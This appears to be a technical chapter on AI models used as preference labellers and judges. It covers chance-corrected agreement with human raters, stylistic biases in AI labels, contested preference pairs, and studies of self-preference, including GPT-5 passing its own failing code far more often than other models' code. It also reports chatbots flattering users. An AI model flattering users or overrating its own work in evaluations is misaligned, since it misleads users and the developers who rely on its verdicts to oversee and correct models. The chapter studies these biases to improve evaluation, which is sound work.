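Cui and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same kind. They had three students judge each of 400 pairs of answers and counted how often the students' verdicts matched GPT-4's. Only 100 pairs came from UltraFeedback. The other 300 came from the test sets of AlpacaEval, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, on which GPT-4 compares two answers directly instead of scoring four together. Those 300 therefore seem to test GPT-4 as a pairwise judge, not as UltraFeedback's labeller. The published figures pool all 400 pairs, and a figure for the 100 UltraFeedback pairs alone would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

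GPT-4 matched individual students 59.7% of the time on average, and pairs of students matched each other 54.7% to 58.1% of the time. These figures look low partly because ties count. With three possible verdicts (win, tie or lose), random guesses would agree about a third of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If all three verdicts are equally common, pₑ is 1/3, and GPT-4's 59.7% agreement gives a κ of (0.597 − 0.333) / 0.667, or 0.40. The table applies the same assumption to the other figures.

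| Comparison | Agreement | κ with uniform chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one student (average) | 59.7% | 0.40 |
| Students 1 and 2 | 58.1% | 0.37 |
| Students 2 and 3 | 55.4% | 0.33 |
| Students 1 and 3 | 54.7% | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 and the majority of three students | 68.6% | 0.53 |
| One student and the majority of GPT-4 and the other two students (average) | 61.9% | 0.43 |

The assumption of uniform chance favours a high κ. If raters called only 10% of pairs ties and split the rest evenly, chance agreement would be 41.5%. The κ for GPT-4 and one student would fall to 0.31, and the average for two students would fall from 0.34 to 0.25. GPT-4 is slightly ahead of the students under both assumptions, but each percentage has a margin of error of nearly five points, so the lead could be luck. The study is better evidence that agreement was low, both between GPT-4 and the students and among the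 students themselves.

Chance correction matters most when one verdict is much more common than the others. In an example from *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), two raters each use one of two labels 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so 90% agreement is worse than guessing. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) provides a milder case, comparing AI judges with the majority of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts 75.3% of the time and Gemini-2.5-Pro 73.9%, but their κ values were 0.44 and 0.27. Claude-4-Sonnet's agreement was 50.0%, with a κ of 0.08, so a developer can't assume that any strong model will be an adequate judge.

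The correction also makes some figures easier to compare. Djuhera and colleagues cite UltraFeedback's 59% to 68% agreement with people to explain why their reward model agreed with the dataset's labels on only about 75% of pairs. The raw percentages aren't directly comparable, because the reward model had two possible verdicts and would reach 50% by guessing. After correction, its 75% becomes 0.50, which falls between the 0.40 and 0.53 in the table.

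### Why a majority is easier to match than a person

Cui and colleagues take the 68.6% to mean that GPT-4 "better reflects the collective human preferences", but this rate isn't directly comparable with the 60.3% to 63.3% at which individual students matched the majority. GPT-4 was compared with the majority of the three students, while each student was compared with the majority of the other two students and GPT-4. The students' figures therefore partly measure how well they agree with GPT-4. Three students are too few for a fair comparison, since leaving one out leaves two, who can't form a majority when they disagree.

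We would expect some of the rise from 59.7% to 68.6% anyway, because a majority vote cancels some individual mistakes. Suppose every rater, human or AI, picks the better of two answers 80% of the time and errs independently. Two raters then agree on 68% of pairs. A majority of three is right 90% of the time, so a rater agrees with the majority of three others on 74% of pairs, six points more, even though no rater's judgement has improved.

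An AI labeller can agree with people more often than they agree with each other by always choosing the more popular answer. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% the other, two people picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while the labeller agrees with a random person 60% of the time. Its labels are useful if the developer wants to know what most people like, but they leave out the other 40%, and the higher agreement doesn't make the labeller a better rater than a person.

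Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, avoided the problem by collecting four human verdicts on each of 500 pairs. They measured how well the fourth person and GPT-3.5 Turbo each agreed with the majority of the other three people. The fourth person scored 62.7% and the model 60.5%, with half credit when only one side called a tie. The difference is well within the margin of error. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4, came close to a human rater on this fairer test but didn't beat one.

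The size of the panel matters too. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), an AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.715 with the average scores of 16 experts, while the average correlation between two experts was only 0.158. But averaging 16 people removes most of their individual noise. If the experts are interchangeable, a seventeenth would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 16:

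0.158 / √( (1 + 15 × 0.158) / 16 ) ≈ 0.34

The judge still does much better than 0.34, so the result supports the substitution argument, though less strongly than the original comparison suggests. The result is also rough, since the significance level given for one of the qualities implies that the finding for that quality was based on only about ten answers.

### Tests with current models

He, Shan and colleagues (2026) applied the fair comparison systematically in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, using existing human ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages (programmers' notes explaining a change). Three to nine people rated each item. The researchers compared the AI judge with the median human rating, and each person with the median of the other raters. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance as κ does, but also penalises large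 differences on a rating scale more than small ones.

Some of the apparent superiority of AI judges disappeared when human raters were also compared with a median rating. He and colleagues examined ratings of how well commit messages explained the reason for a change, using the half of the messages on which people differed most. GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was α = 0.63, while agreement among the people was 0.40. But a person's agreement with the median of the others was 0.57, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

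GPT-4-turbo still led in judging the content of the most contested code summaries after this adjustment, so He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place. The person led the other raters by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, more than GPT-4-turbo's 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. Selecting items because certain raters disagreed makes those raters look unreliable, so almost any outside rater looks good by comparison.

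Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the human benchmark on all nine comparisons, although the gap was small or uncertain on two. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored significantly below the benchmark on all nine. On the reasons given in commit messages, they scored 0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.78 for a person and 0.75 for the original GPT-4 judge.

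These results probably understate how well the newer models can judge a behavioural fix. He and colleagues reused prompts written for older models, and the older judges were the best of several that the original researchers had tried. α also falls if a judge is stricter than people by a constant amount. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* found this kind of strictness when AI judges decided whether an answer met a requirement. If a judge takes one point off every answer, its scores for π₀ and π₁ both drop by a point and the difference between them stays the same. A before-and-after check therefore still works with a strict judge, as long as the strictness doesn't depend on the behaviour that the fix changed.

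Other recent work is much more favourable to AI labels. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, argue that human labels don't deserve priority over a good model's. They took classification tasks from 14 political science studies, drew 100 texts from each, and gave the same written rules to 13 language models, three PhD students and 165 crowd workers. Apart from one older and weaker model, the language models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The crowd workers agreed with the students much less often.

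Nakamura and colleagues also found that the models tended to disagree with each other on the same texts that divided the students, and that clarifying a vague rule increased agreement among people as well as between people and models. Neither result would be expected if the models simply misunderstood the task. The researchers conclude that ambiguous texts and rules cause much of the disagreement, so a model that differs from a person is not necessarily wrong. This gives developers a good reason not to assume that replacing a strong judge with cheap crowd labels improves the check.

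The result may not carry over fully to preference labels. The political science tasks involve deciding whether a text belongs in a category defined by the rules. People who compare two chatbot answers usually have much less guidance. The three PhD students were also the paper's authors, so they presumably read the rules more carefully than most raters would.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, got a different result with chatbot answers. In their study, 33 graduate computing students judged 720 pairs of answers from a dataset by Anthropic, with two students on each pair. The students scored each answer separately on one occasion and compared the two directly on another. Strict agreement was 54% in one format and 59% in the other, with κ at about 0.4 in both. But the students mostly disagreed on different pairs in the two formats.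 Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few pairs are inherently ambiguous.

Differences in study design help reconcile the two findings. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, so each student could apply a different standard. With only two students per pair, chance also strongly affects which pairs show disagreement, which would reduce the overlap even if some pairs really were harder to judge. Clear rules remove much of this variation and leave the ambiguity of the texts themselves.

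An AI judge may agree most closely with people when its rubric describes a specific behaviour. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) supports this. It asked six people and an AI judge whether a response committed a particular violation. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76). A developer can write a similarly specific question for flattery, such as whether an answer praises a story for a quality it lacks.

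*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) is closer still to the flattery case, since it studies how models respond when a user disagrees with them. One of its measures sorts what happens to the model's original claim into four categories. On this measure, κ was 0.52 between the AI judge and a human expert, and 0.54 between two experts. The paper infers that much of the difficulty lies in the fine distinctions rather than in the judge. However, when both experts agreed, the judge chose the same category only 44.9% of the time. These should have been the easy cases, so the judge itself seems to have been part of the problem. This figure rose to 85.2% when the only question was whether the model kept or dropped its claim, and it was between 84% and 96% on most other measures. A developer could trust this judge to detect that π₁ gives way less often, but not to sort its claims into the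 four categories.

### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

A single agreement figure combines random and systematic disagreement. When disagreement is random, the judge sometimes favours the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one, and a repeat run may reverse the verdict. With enough prompts, these errors largely cancel out, although they make a real difference between π₀ and π₁ look smaller. Systematic disagreement always favours the same kind of answer, so adding prompts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

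AI judges make random errors. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each on the comparisons from Zheng and colleagues' study, with the same prompts and settings. Even the most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. On a separate test of whether summaries matched their source articles, taking the majority verdict of three runs raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy against human labels only from 79.4% to 80.6%, and Llama 3.1's from 59.1% to 61.4%. Most errors remained, so random variation was not their main cause on that test.

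Adding a second model may not remove the first model's biases. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models tended to agree with each other more than people did, and they suggest that the models may share biases and lack diversity. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people. The models' choices of the better answer correlated only moderately with the students' choices, and there was little agreement on how much better that answer was. This low agreement is a problem for any check that averages the size of score differences.

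A judge can agree with people on most pairs and still fail completely on the behaviour the developer is trying to fix. Suppose that 50 of the developer's 1,000 held-out pairs contrast a frank answer with a flattering one, and that people prefer the frank one. A judge that picks the flattering answer in all 50, but agrees with people on 90% of the other 950, agrees with them on 85.5% overall. That is about the same as GPT-4's 85% on Zheng and colleagues' two-part questions. The developer therefore needs to measure agreement on those 50 pairs separately, although 50 is a small sample.

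Agreement can also vary by subject. When Cui and colleagues had people re-judge the model trained on UltraFeedback, GPT-4 disagreed with them mainly on reasoning tasks. On those tasks, an expert's check of the correct answers supported the human judgments.

### The traits that AI labels reward

The most direct evidence of systematic differences comes from Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, who compared human and AI labels on the same answers. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo each labelled about 10,000 pairs. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, recorded which answer in each pair was more verbose, more formal and so on. Findeis and colleagues then measured how strongly each set of labels favoured a trait:

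strength = κ × relevance

Here κ is the chance-corrected agreement between "this answer is preferred" and "this answer has more of the trait", and relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer has more of it. A positive strength means that the labels reward the trait, and a negative one means that they penalise it. These were the five traits on which the sets of labels differed most:

| Trait of the answer | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
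|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

All five sets of labels reward and penalise the same traits, though to different degrees, which supports using AI labels in place of human ones. GPT-4-Turbo and the non-experts treat length almost identically, while the experts differ from both. GPT-4-Turbo favours formatting, formal language and bold text more than any of the human groups do. Findeis and colleagues suggest that AI labels, and to a lesser extent those of non-experts, may reflect simpler rules of thumb.

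The effects are modest. If nearly every pair differs in length, a strength of 0.38 means the longer answer was preferred about 69% of the time, compared with 65% or 66% for the experts. But the difference between π₀ and π₁ may be just as small. If the fix for flattery also makes answers shorter and plainer, that change will make π₁ look worse under AI labels than under expert labels, and the developer may mistake this for a loss of helpfulness.

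These figures are correlations and don't show what caused the choices. Longer answers often contain more useful information, and GPT-4 doesn't always favour an answer just for being longer. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by adding to each a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in 8.7% of cases, while Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each did so in 91.3%.

The toolkit also tracks how much an answer compliments the user. This is not among the five largest differences in the table, but a strong preference for compliments could still be missed because strength can never exceed relevance. If only 5% of pairs differ in how much they compliment the user, the strength is at most 0.05, even for a labeller that always prefers the more complimentary answer.

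### Pairs with no single correct label

So far, disagreement among people has served mainly as a benchmark for AI judges, but it also raises the question of whether a correct label exists. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs on which human raters preferred different answers, excluding pairs where every preference was slight. The pairs they examined made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, a dataset with three to five raters per pair.

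Most of these disagreements looked reasonable. Zhang and colleagues went through samples by hand and found that differences in taste or unclear prompts had influenced more than 75% of them. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. For example, one prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. People differ over which answer they prefer, and more careful rating would not change that. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) makes the same argument about experts, treating their disagreements as something to study and not merely as noise to clean up.

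When people disagree about which of two answers is better, the accurate label is a proportion, such as 60% for one answer and 40% for the other. A binarised label records only a win for one answer, and an AI judge tends to do the same. On MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues' judge declared a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that divided people and 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed. On HelpSteer2, it declared a winner somewhat less often when people were divided (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%).

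When people disagreed about whether the chatbot should have complied with a request or refused it, the judge preferred the compliant answer in 68% of pairs and the refusal in 18%. If a developer used this judge to check a fix for needless refusals, it would tend to count extra compliance as an improvement even where many people would have wanted a refusal. It would also tend to mark down a fix that made the model more cautious, including in cases where many people would have preferred the caution.

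Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from benchmarks of general ability. That makes sense for a side-effect check, where the developer wants clear cases of damage. On the target axis, it could remove the prompts the check needs. People will often differ over how blunt a chatbot should be about someone's short story, and a set of only undisputed cases would be little help in judging whether π₁ has become too harsh. The developer can instead keep several human verdicts for each pair and compare the proportions.

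The form of the question also affects the label. Bansal and colleagues asked for both separate scores and direct comparisons of the same answers. The preference implied by the scores differed from the direct comparison in 58% of cases for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. People tended to give higher scores to answers with more information, but cared more about accuracy when comparing two answers directly. UltraFeedback's labels come from scores, so direct comparisons might have produced different labels.

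Many of these conflicts probably involve ties. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4's scores and its direct comparisons agreed 70% of the time with ties included, and 97% of the time when both methods picked a winner. The two methods rarely picked opposite winners, but often one gave a tie where the other picked a winner. This matters for developers comparing two versions of the same chatbot, who often want to know whether there is any difference at all.

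### Whose preferences count

The substitution argument also depends on people's preferences being the right standard, which is most doubtful for flattery. Findeis and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT because it flattered users and agreed with them too much. They also compared the public release of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with an experimental version that competed for votes on Chatbot Arena, and found the experimental version more enthusiastic in almost every comparison, with a strength of 0.95. Meta may well have thought that enthusiasm wins votes, though the comparison doesn't prove it. If people do reward flattery, a labeller that matched them perfectly would too, and would mark a successful fix for flattery as a failure.

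Experts and non-experts differ over length, and users and outside raters could differ much more over flattery. Someone who has just pasted in their own short story may enjoy hearing that it is a triumph, while a student who is paid to compare two replies and has no stake in the story may find the praise absurd. The developer therefore has to decide whose judgement a good answer should satisfy before measuring how well the AI labels match it. For the short story, a reasonable choice would be people who know something about fiction and didn't write the piece. Neither Cui and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues recruited raters on that basis, so their agreement figures give little idea of how well GPT-4 would agree with such people.

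## Self-preference: when a model scores its own answers

GPT-4 wrote some of the UltraFeedback answers that it scored. Since four of the 17 models answered each prompt, roughly 235 of the developer's 1,000 held-out prompts should include an answer by GPT-4. If GPT-4 overrates its own writing, its answer will tend to be labelled "chosen" for those prompts even when another answer is better. The same problem can arise when the developer tests a fix, if the model that judges the new answers also wrote them.

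### What counts as self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality warrants. A judge that usually picks its own answers may simply write better ones, and a judge that passes its own faulty answers may be equally lenient with other models. For example, a judge with no self-preference that passes 40% of all faulty answers will pass about 40% of its own. Measuring self-preference therefore requires comparing the judge's verdicts on its own answers with the true quality of those answers, and with its verdicts on other models' answers of the same quality.

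Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give a formula for the first comparison. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on many prompts. Let A be the share of prompts on which its own answer really is better, and S the average probability that it picks its own answer. The bias is S − A, which splits into two parts:

bias = (1 − A) × U − A × (1 − R)

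Here U is the average probability that the judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and R is the same probability when its answer is better. The first part of the bias, unearned credit, is the share of prompts where the judge picks its own worse answer. The second, unrecognised merit, is the share where it rejects its own better answer. Suppose the judge's answer is better on 60 prompts out of 100. It picks its own answer on 54 of those 60, and also on 20 of the 40 where its answer is worse. It therefore picks its own answer 74 times, although that answer is better only 60 times. The bias is 14 points, which is 20 of unearned credit minus 6 of unrecognised merit. The two parts can also cancel, so a judge with 20 points of each has a bias of zero even though 40% of its verdicts are wrong.

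A positive bias doesn't prove favouritism either. Suppose a judge chooses between two answers at random, and its own answers are better on only 30% of prompts. It picks its own answer half the time, so its bias is 20 points, but it would overrate any equally weak model by the same amount, which is why the second comparison matters.

### Tasks with an answer key

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths problems, MMLU multiple-choice questions and short programming tasks with automatic tests to avoid disputes about quality. Eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and opposite verdicts counted as a tie.

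The models that were better at a task picked their own answers more often and were also more accurate judges. To see how much of the preference was justified, the researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When the largest Qwen model picked its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time, compared with 95% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On the other two tasks, the figures for these models were between 81% and 89%.

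These percentages depend heavily on how often the judge's own answer is right, so they are less reassuring than they look. A strong model that is correct in 95% of such pairs can score 95% by always picking its own answer. Self-preference is easier to detect when the judge got the problem wrong and the other model got it right. In those cases, Qwen2.5-72B still picked its own answer 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on MMLU. On both tasks, stronger models did this more often than weaker ones, although they had fewer wrong answers.

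One explanation is that a strong model fails only on hard problems. If it couldn't solve a problem, it may also struggle to recognise the solution when judging, and would make the same mistake about anyone's answer.

### Swapping in another model's mistake

Roytburg and colleagues tested that explanation directly. They took questions that the judge had got wrong and a rival model had got right, and measured how likely the judge was to pick its own wrong answer over the rival's. They then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. The question is just as hard the second time, but the judge no longer has an answer of its own to favour. The excess is the difference between the two probabilities:

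excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

On tasks without an answer key, an answer counted as wrong if other models judged it worse than the rival's. The researchers applied this test to four earlier studies, including the one by Chen, Wei and colleagues, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the judge's general difficulty with the question explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. For example, Gemma-2-27B picked its own wrong answers to maths problems 42.7% of the time, only 1.4 percentage points more often than it picked other models' wrong answers.

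The 89.6% figure slightly overstates the reduction. It averages the percentage reductions for individual judges, some of which exceed 100% because the judge was harsher on its own mistakes than on other models'. Capping those reductions at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. Some results also lost significance because they rested on very few questions. Qwen2.5-7B's excess in maths was 9.4 points, but it narrowly missed the usual significance threshold because it came from only 29 wrong answers.

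The remaining excess is concentrated in the larger models. On MMLU, it rose steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19.3 for the 72-billion-parameter one, and it was 23.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B. Developers usually want the strongest judge they can get, so the average over all 16 models may understate the excess in the judges they use.

The third model's answer might be more blatantly wrong than the judge's, so Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test using only third models that gave the same wrong answer, and again using only those of similar ability. The results were noisier but broadly similar.

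GPT-4's results are especially relevant because of its role in UltraFeedback. On two sets of news summaries, it was 18 and 23 points less likely to pick its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones, which is some evidence against favouritism. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, and the other models' summaries came from newer models such as Llama 3.1 405B, whose losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's.

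The swap identifies the cause of the errors but doesn't remove them. Gemma-2-27B still endorsed over 40% of its own wrong answers in maths, and a developer who relied on its verdicts would be misled just as often as if self-preference had caused the errors.

### GPT-5 and its own failing code

A judge might be fairer if it had to check specific requirements instead of choosing a winner. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with requirements that a computer can verify. In one experiment, 12 models wrote programs for 177 coding problems. The same models then read each program and said which of 5,685 tests it would pass. Running the tests showed whether each prediction was correct.

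To separate self-preference from leniency, the researchers used a ratio:

ratio = (share of its own failed tests that the judge passes) / (share of unrelated models' failed tests that it passes)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The bottom figure averages over models from other families. Five of the 12 judges show the range of results:

| Judge | Own failed tests it passed | Unrelated models' failed tests it passed | Ratio |
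|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

This ratio alone is a poor basis for choosing a judge. GPT-5 had by far the highest ratio, but it was also the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Gemma 3 27B showed almost no self-preference, but it was nearly useless as a judge because it passed about half of all failing tests.

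The ratio of 20 also compares different kinds of failure. GPT-5 failed only 337 tests, and its mistakes were probably subtler than those of weaker models. Pombal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on tests that GPT-5 and one other model had both failed. The ratio fell to 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. Each comparison used fewer than 250 tests, and the true margins of error are wider than the calculated ones, because the calculation treats each test as independent. A faulty program often fails many tests at once, so one misreading of it can produce many wrong verdicts. The size of GPT-5's bias is therefore uncertain, but a ratio well above 1 is hard to explain without some bias.

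On simpler requirements, such as writing a reply without commas, the evidence was much weaker. GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, but it had failed only 32 requirements and, as judge, wrongly passed seven of them. Only two of the 12 judges had a ratio significantly above 1.

The third benchmark, HealthBench, is closer to ordinary chat. It has 5,000 medical conversations and written criteria for a good reply, some of them about tone. It has no answer key, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges from different model families as the standard. After subtracting each judge's average leniency toward all models, they found that Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points out of 100 and GPT-5 by 4.6.

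Gemma's 10.9 points are probably not all self-preference, because six other judges also overrated Gemma 3 4B by three to five points. The smaller figure for GPT-5 is more convincing evidence of self-preference, because most other judges underrated GPT-5, and the two that overrated it, both Claude models, did so by less than two points. Self-preference was greater on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy. The estimate for communication is very imprecise, but it should worry developers testing for flattery, which is largely a matter of how a model talks to people.

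These findings are more consistent than the headline figures suggest. Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested older and smaller models, and found little self-preference except in the larger ones. Most of the judges that Pombal and colleagues tested also had ratios fairly close to 1, and the extreme result came from one very strong model.

### Gold judges for answers without a key

Most chat has no answer key, so some researchers use the verdicts of other models in its place. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had three models unrelated to the judges under test vote on each pair. They call the combined verdicts "gold judgments" and measure self-preference as

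DBG score = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the gold judges give them

For example, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers against Llama-3.1-70B's, giving them a win rate of 52.3% when the gold judges gave them 54.5%. Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, and the difference between the two models' ratings looks like mild self-preference by one of them.

The researchers compared the gold judgments with human ones on 100 prompts. The win rates were close, at 66% and 63%, but the verdicts matched on only 74% of the prompts. The gold judgments may therefore be good enough for estimating an overall win rate, even though many of the individual verdicts are doubtful.

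Smaller models had much higher DBG scores. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version 2.1, so the researchers recommend larger judges. But a very small model's score may mostly reflect guessing. If a judge's answers deserve to win 8% of the time but it picks at random, it will give itself a 50% win rate, which is 42 points too high. In Roytburg and colleagues' results on the same benchmark, Qwen2.5-0.5B picked its own worse answers 49.8% of the time and other models' worse answers 50.0% of the time, which supports this reading.

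The theory behind the DBG score also shows why self-preference matters so much for checking a fix. Chen, Wang and colleagues treat it as a bonus b that the judge adds to its own answer in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the true quality gap is δ, the bonus changes the win probability by

σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

A bonus of 0.5 shifts the preference probability by 12 points when the two answers are equally good, but by less than two points when δ is 3. The answers of π₀ and π₁ are usually close in quality, which is where a small bonus biases the comparison most.

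*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference on pairs of answers of similar quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 other models to 100 prompts, and pairs scoring within a quarter of a point out of 10 counted as equal. Each judge's self-preference was how often it picked its own answer in both orders, minus how often it picked a designated answer when both came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself by 30.7 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured itself by 22.9. Eight models significantly favoured themselves and nine significantly disfavoured themselves.

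The subtraction removes less than Yang and colleagues suggest. The designated answer is an arbitrary one of the two, so the baseline mainly measures how often the judge gives a firm verdict. If a judge favours long answers and also writes them, the method will count that as self-preference, even if the judge favours long answers equally whoever wrote them. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a judge's bias is the same across tasks, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 overrated its own code and apparently underrated its own chat answers.

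### Whether reasoning before the verdict helps

Chen, Wei and colleagues recommend having the judge reason before it decides. In their experiments, judges that wrote out their reasoning picked their own wrong answers less often, and models trained to reason at length did so least often. The improvement was larger in maths and programming than on MMLU.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the reasoning test with their swap and called the results inconsistent. With reasoning, the excess in maths rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but fell from 12.4 to 8.3 for the 32-billion one. Their results are somewhat more favourable to reasoning than their conclusion, since the excess fell in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and task. But the comparison is rough, because the tests with and without reasoning used very different numbers of questions.

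Pombal and colleagues varied how much GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned about simple requirements and found that more reasoning did not reduce self-preference. Claude's accuracy rose from 84% to 92% with more reasoning, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from about 1.0 to 1.6. Yang and colleagues found that asking judges to explain themselves first sometimes slightly increased self-preference.

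Part of the dispute comes from the choice of measure. Suppose a judge passes 30% of its own faulty answers and 20% of other models' faulty answers, and reasoning cuts these rates to 20% and 10%. By Chen, Wei and colleagues' measure, harmful self-preference has fallen by a third. But the gap between the two rates is still 10 percentage points, and their ratio has risen from 1.5 to 2. Reasoning seems worth using because it makes verdicts more accurate, but a developer shouldn't count on it to make a judge impartial.

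Splitting the verdict into parts may reduce self-preference more. Yang and colleagues had four biased judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice as the verdict. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average across the four judges. It fell by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the other three improved much less on average.

### Panels of judges

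Another remedy is to combine judges from different families, so that the others can outvote a model that favours its own answers. Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five that decided by majority vote. On the coding tests, GPT-5 alone was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, and the panel reduced this ratio to 4.2. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On the simpler requirements, most of the ratios fell a little, but none of the reductions was significant by itself.

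The remaining 4.2 is unlikely to be all self-preference. GPT-5 had one vote in five, so it could change the outcome only when the other four were split evenly. The other judges must also have missed many of GPT-5's errors, presumably because those errors were subtle. Pombal and colleagues found direct evidence of shared mistakes. Among tests that every model had failed, the judges wrongly passed the same ones more often than chance would predict.

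It is less clear what makes a good panel. Pombal and colleagues conclude that including accurate judges matters most and that mixing families helps a little. But their analysis predicts the average self-preference of the panel's individual members, not the self-preference of its joint verdict, and this average was higher when the members were more accurate. A developer checking a fix can more simply leave the fixed model off the panel so that it can't favour its own answers, although a related model on the panel may still favour them.

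### When the judge is the model being fixed

Suppose the flattering chatbot, π₀, was also the labeller, and the developer now has it score answers from both π₀ and π₁. Self-preference, like uniform strictness, doesn't bias the comparison if it affects both versions equally. This is plausible when the fix barely changes an answer. For example, π₁ may answer a question about vitamin D almost exactly as π₀ would, so self-preference should affect both scores by about the same amount.

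The bias no longer cancels out if the fix makes the answers less recognisable as the judge's own. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each answer. On the coding tests, the self-preference ratio was 1.9 for answers the judge recognised as its own and 0.7 for the rest. Recognised answers may differ in other ways, but Chen, Wang and colleagues also found evidence suggesting that style matters. When they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two models' answers in the same lively style, Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

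*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style completely by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated the selections without knowing who had made them. Seven gave their own selections higher scores on average, but the gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same score. When the researchers told a judge that a selection was its own, the judge scored it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than when they attributed it to another model, whether or not the label was true.

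A fix for flattery changes much of what makes a chatbot's writing recognisable, such as warm openings and lavish praise. With π₀ as the judge, π₁'s franker answers may lose the bonus that π₀'s answers still get. If the two versions are equally helpful and the lost bonus is worth 0.5 in the Bradley–Terry formula, π₁ will win only 38% of comparisons, and the fix will appear to have reduced helpfulness when it did not. With π₁ as the judge, the bias would favour π₁ and could hide a real loss. None of these studies had a model judge its own answers from before and after a fix, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

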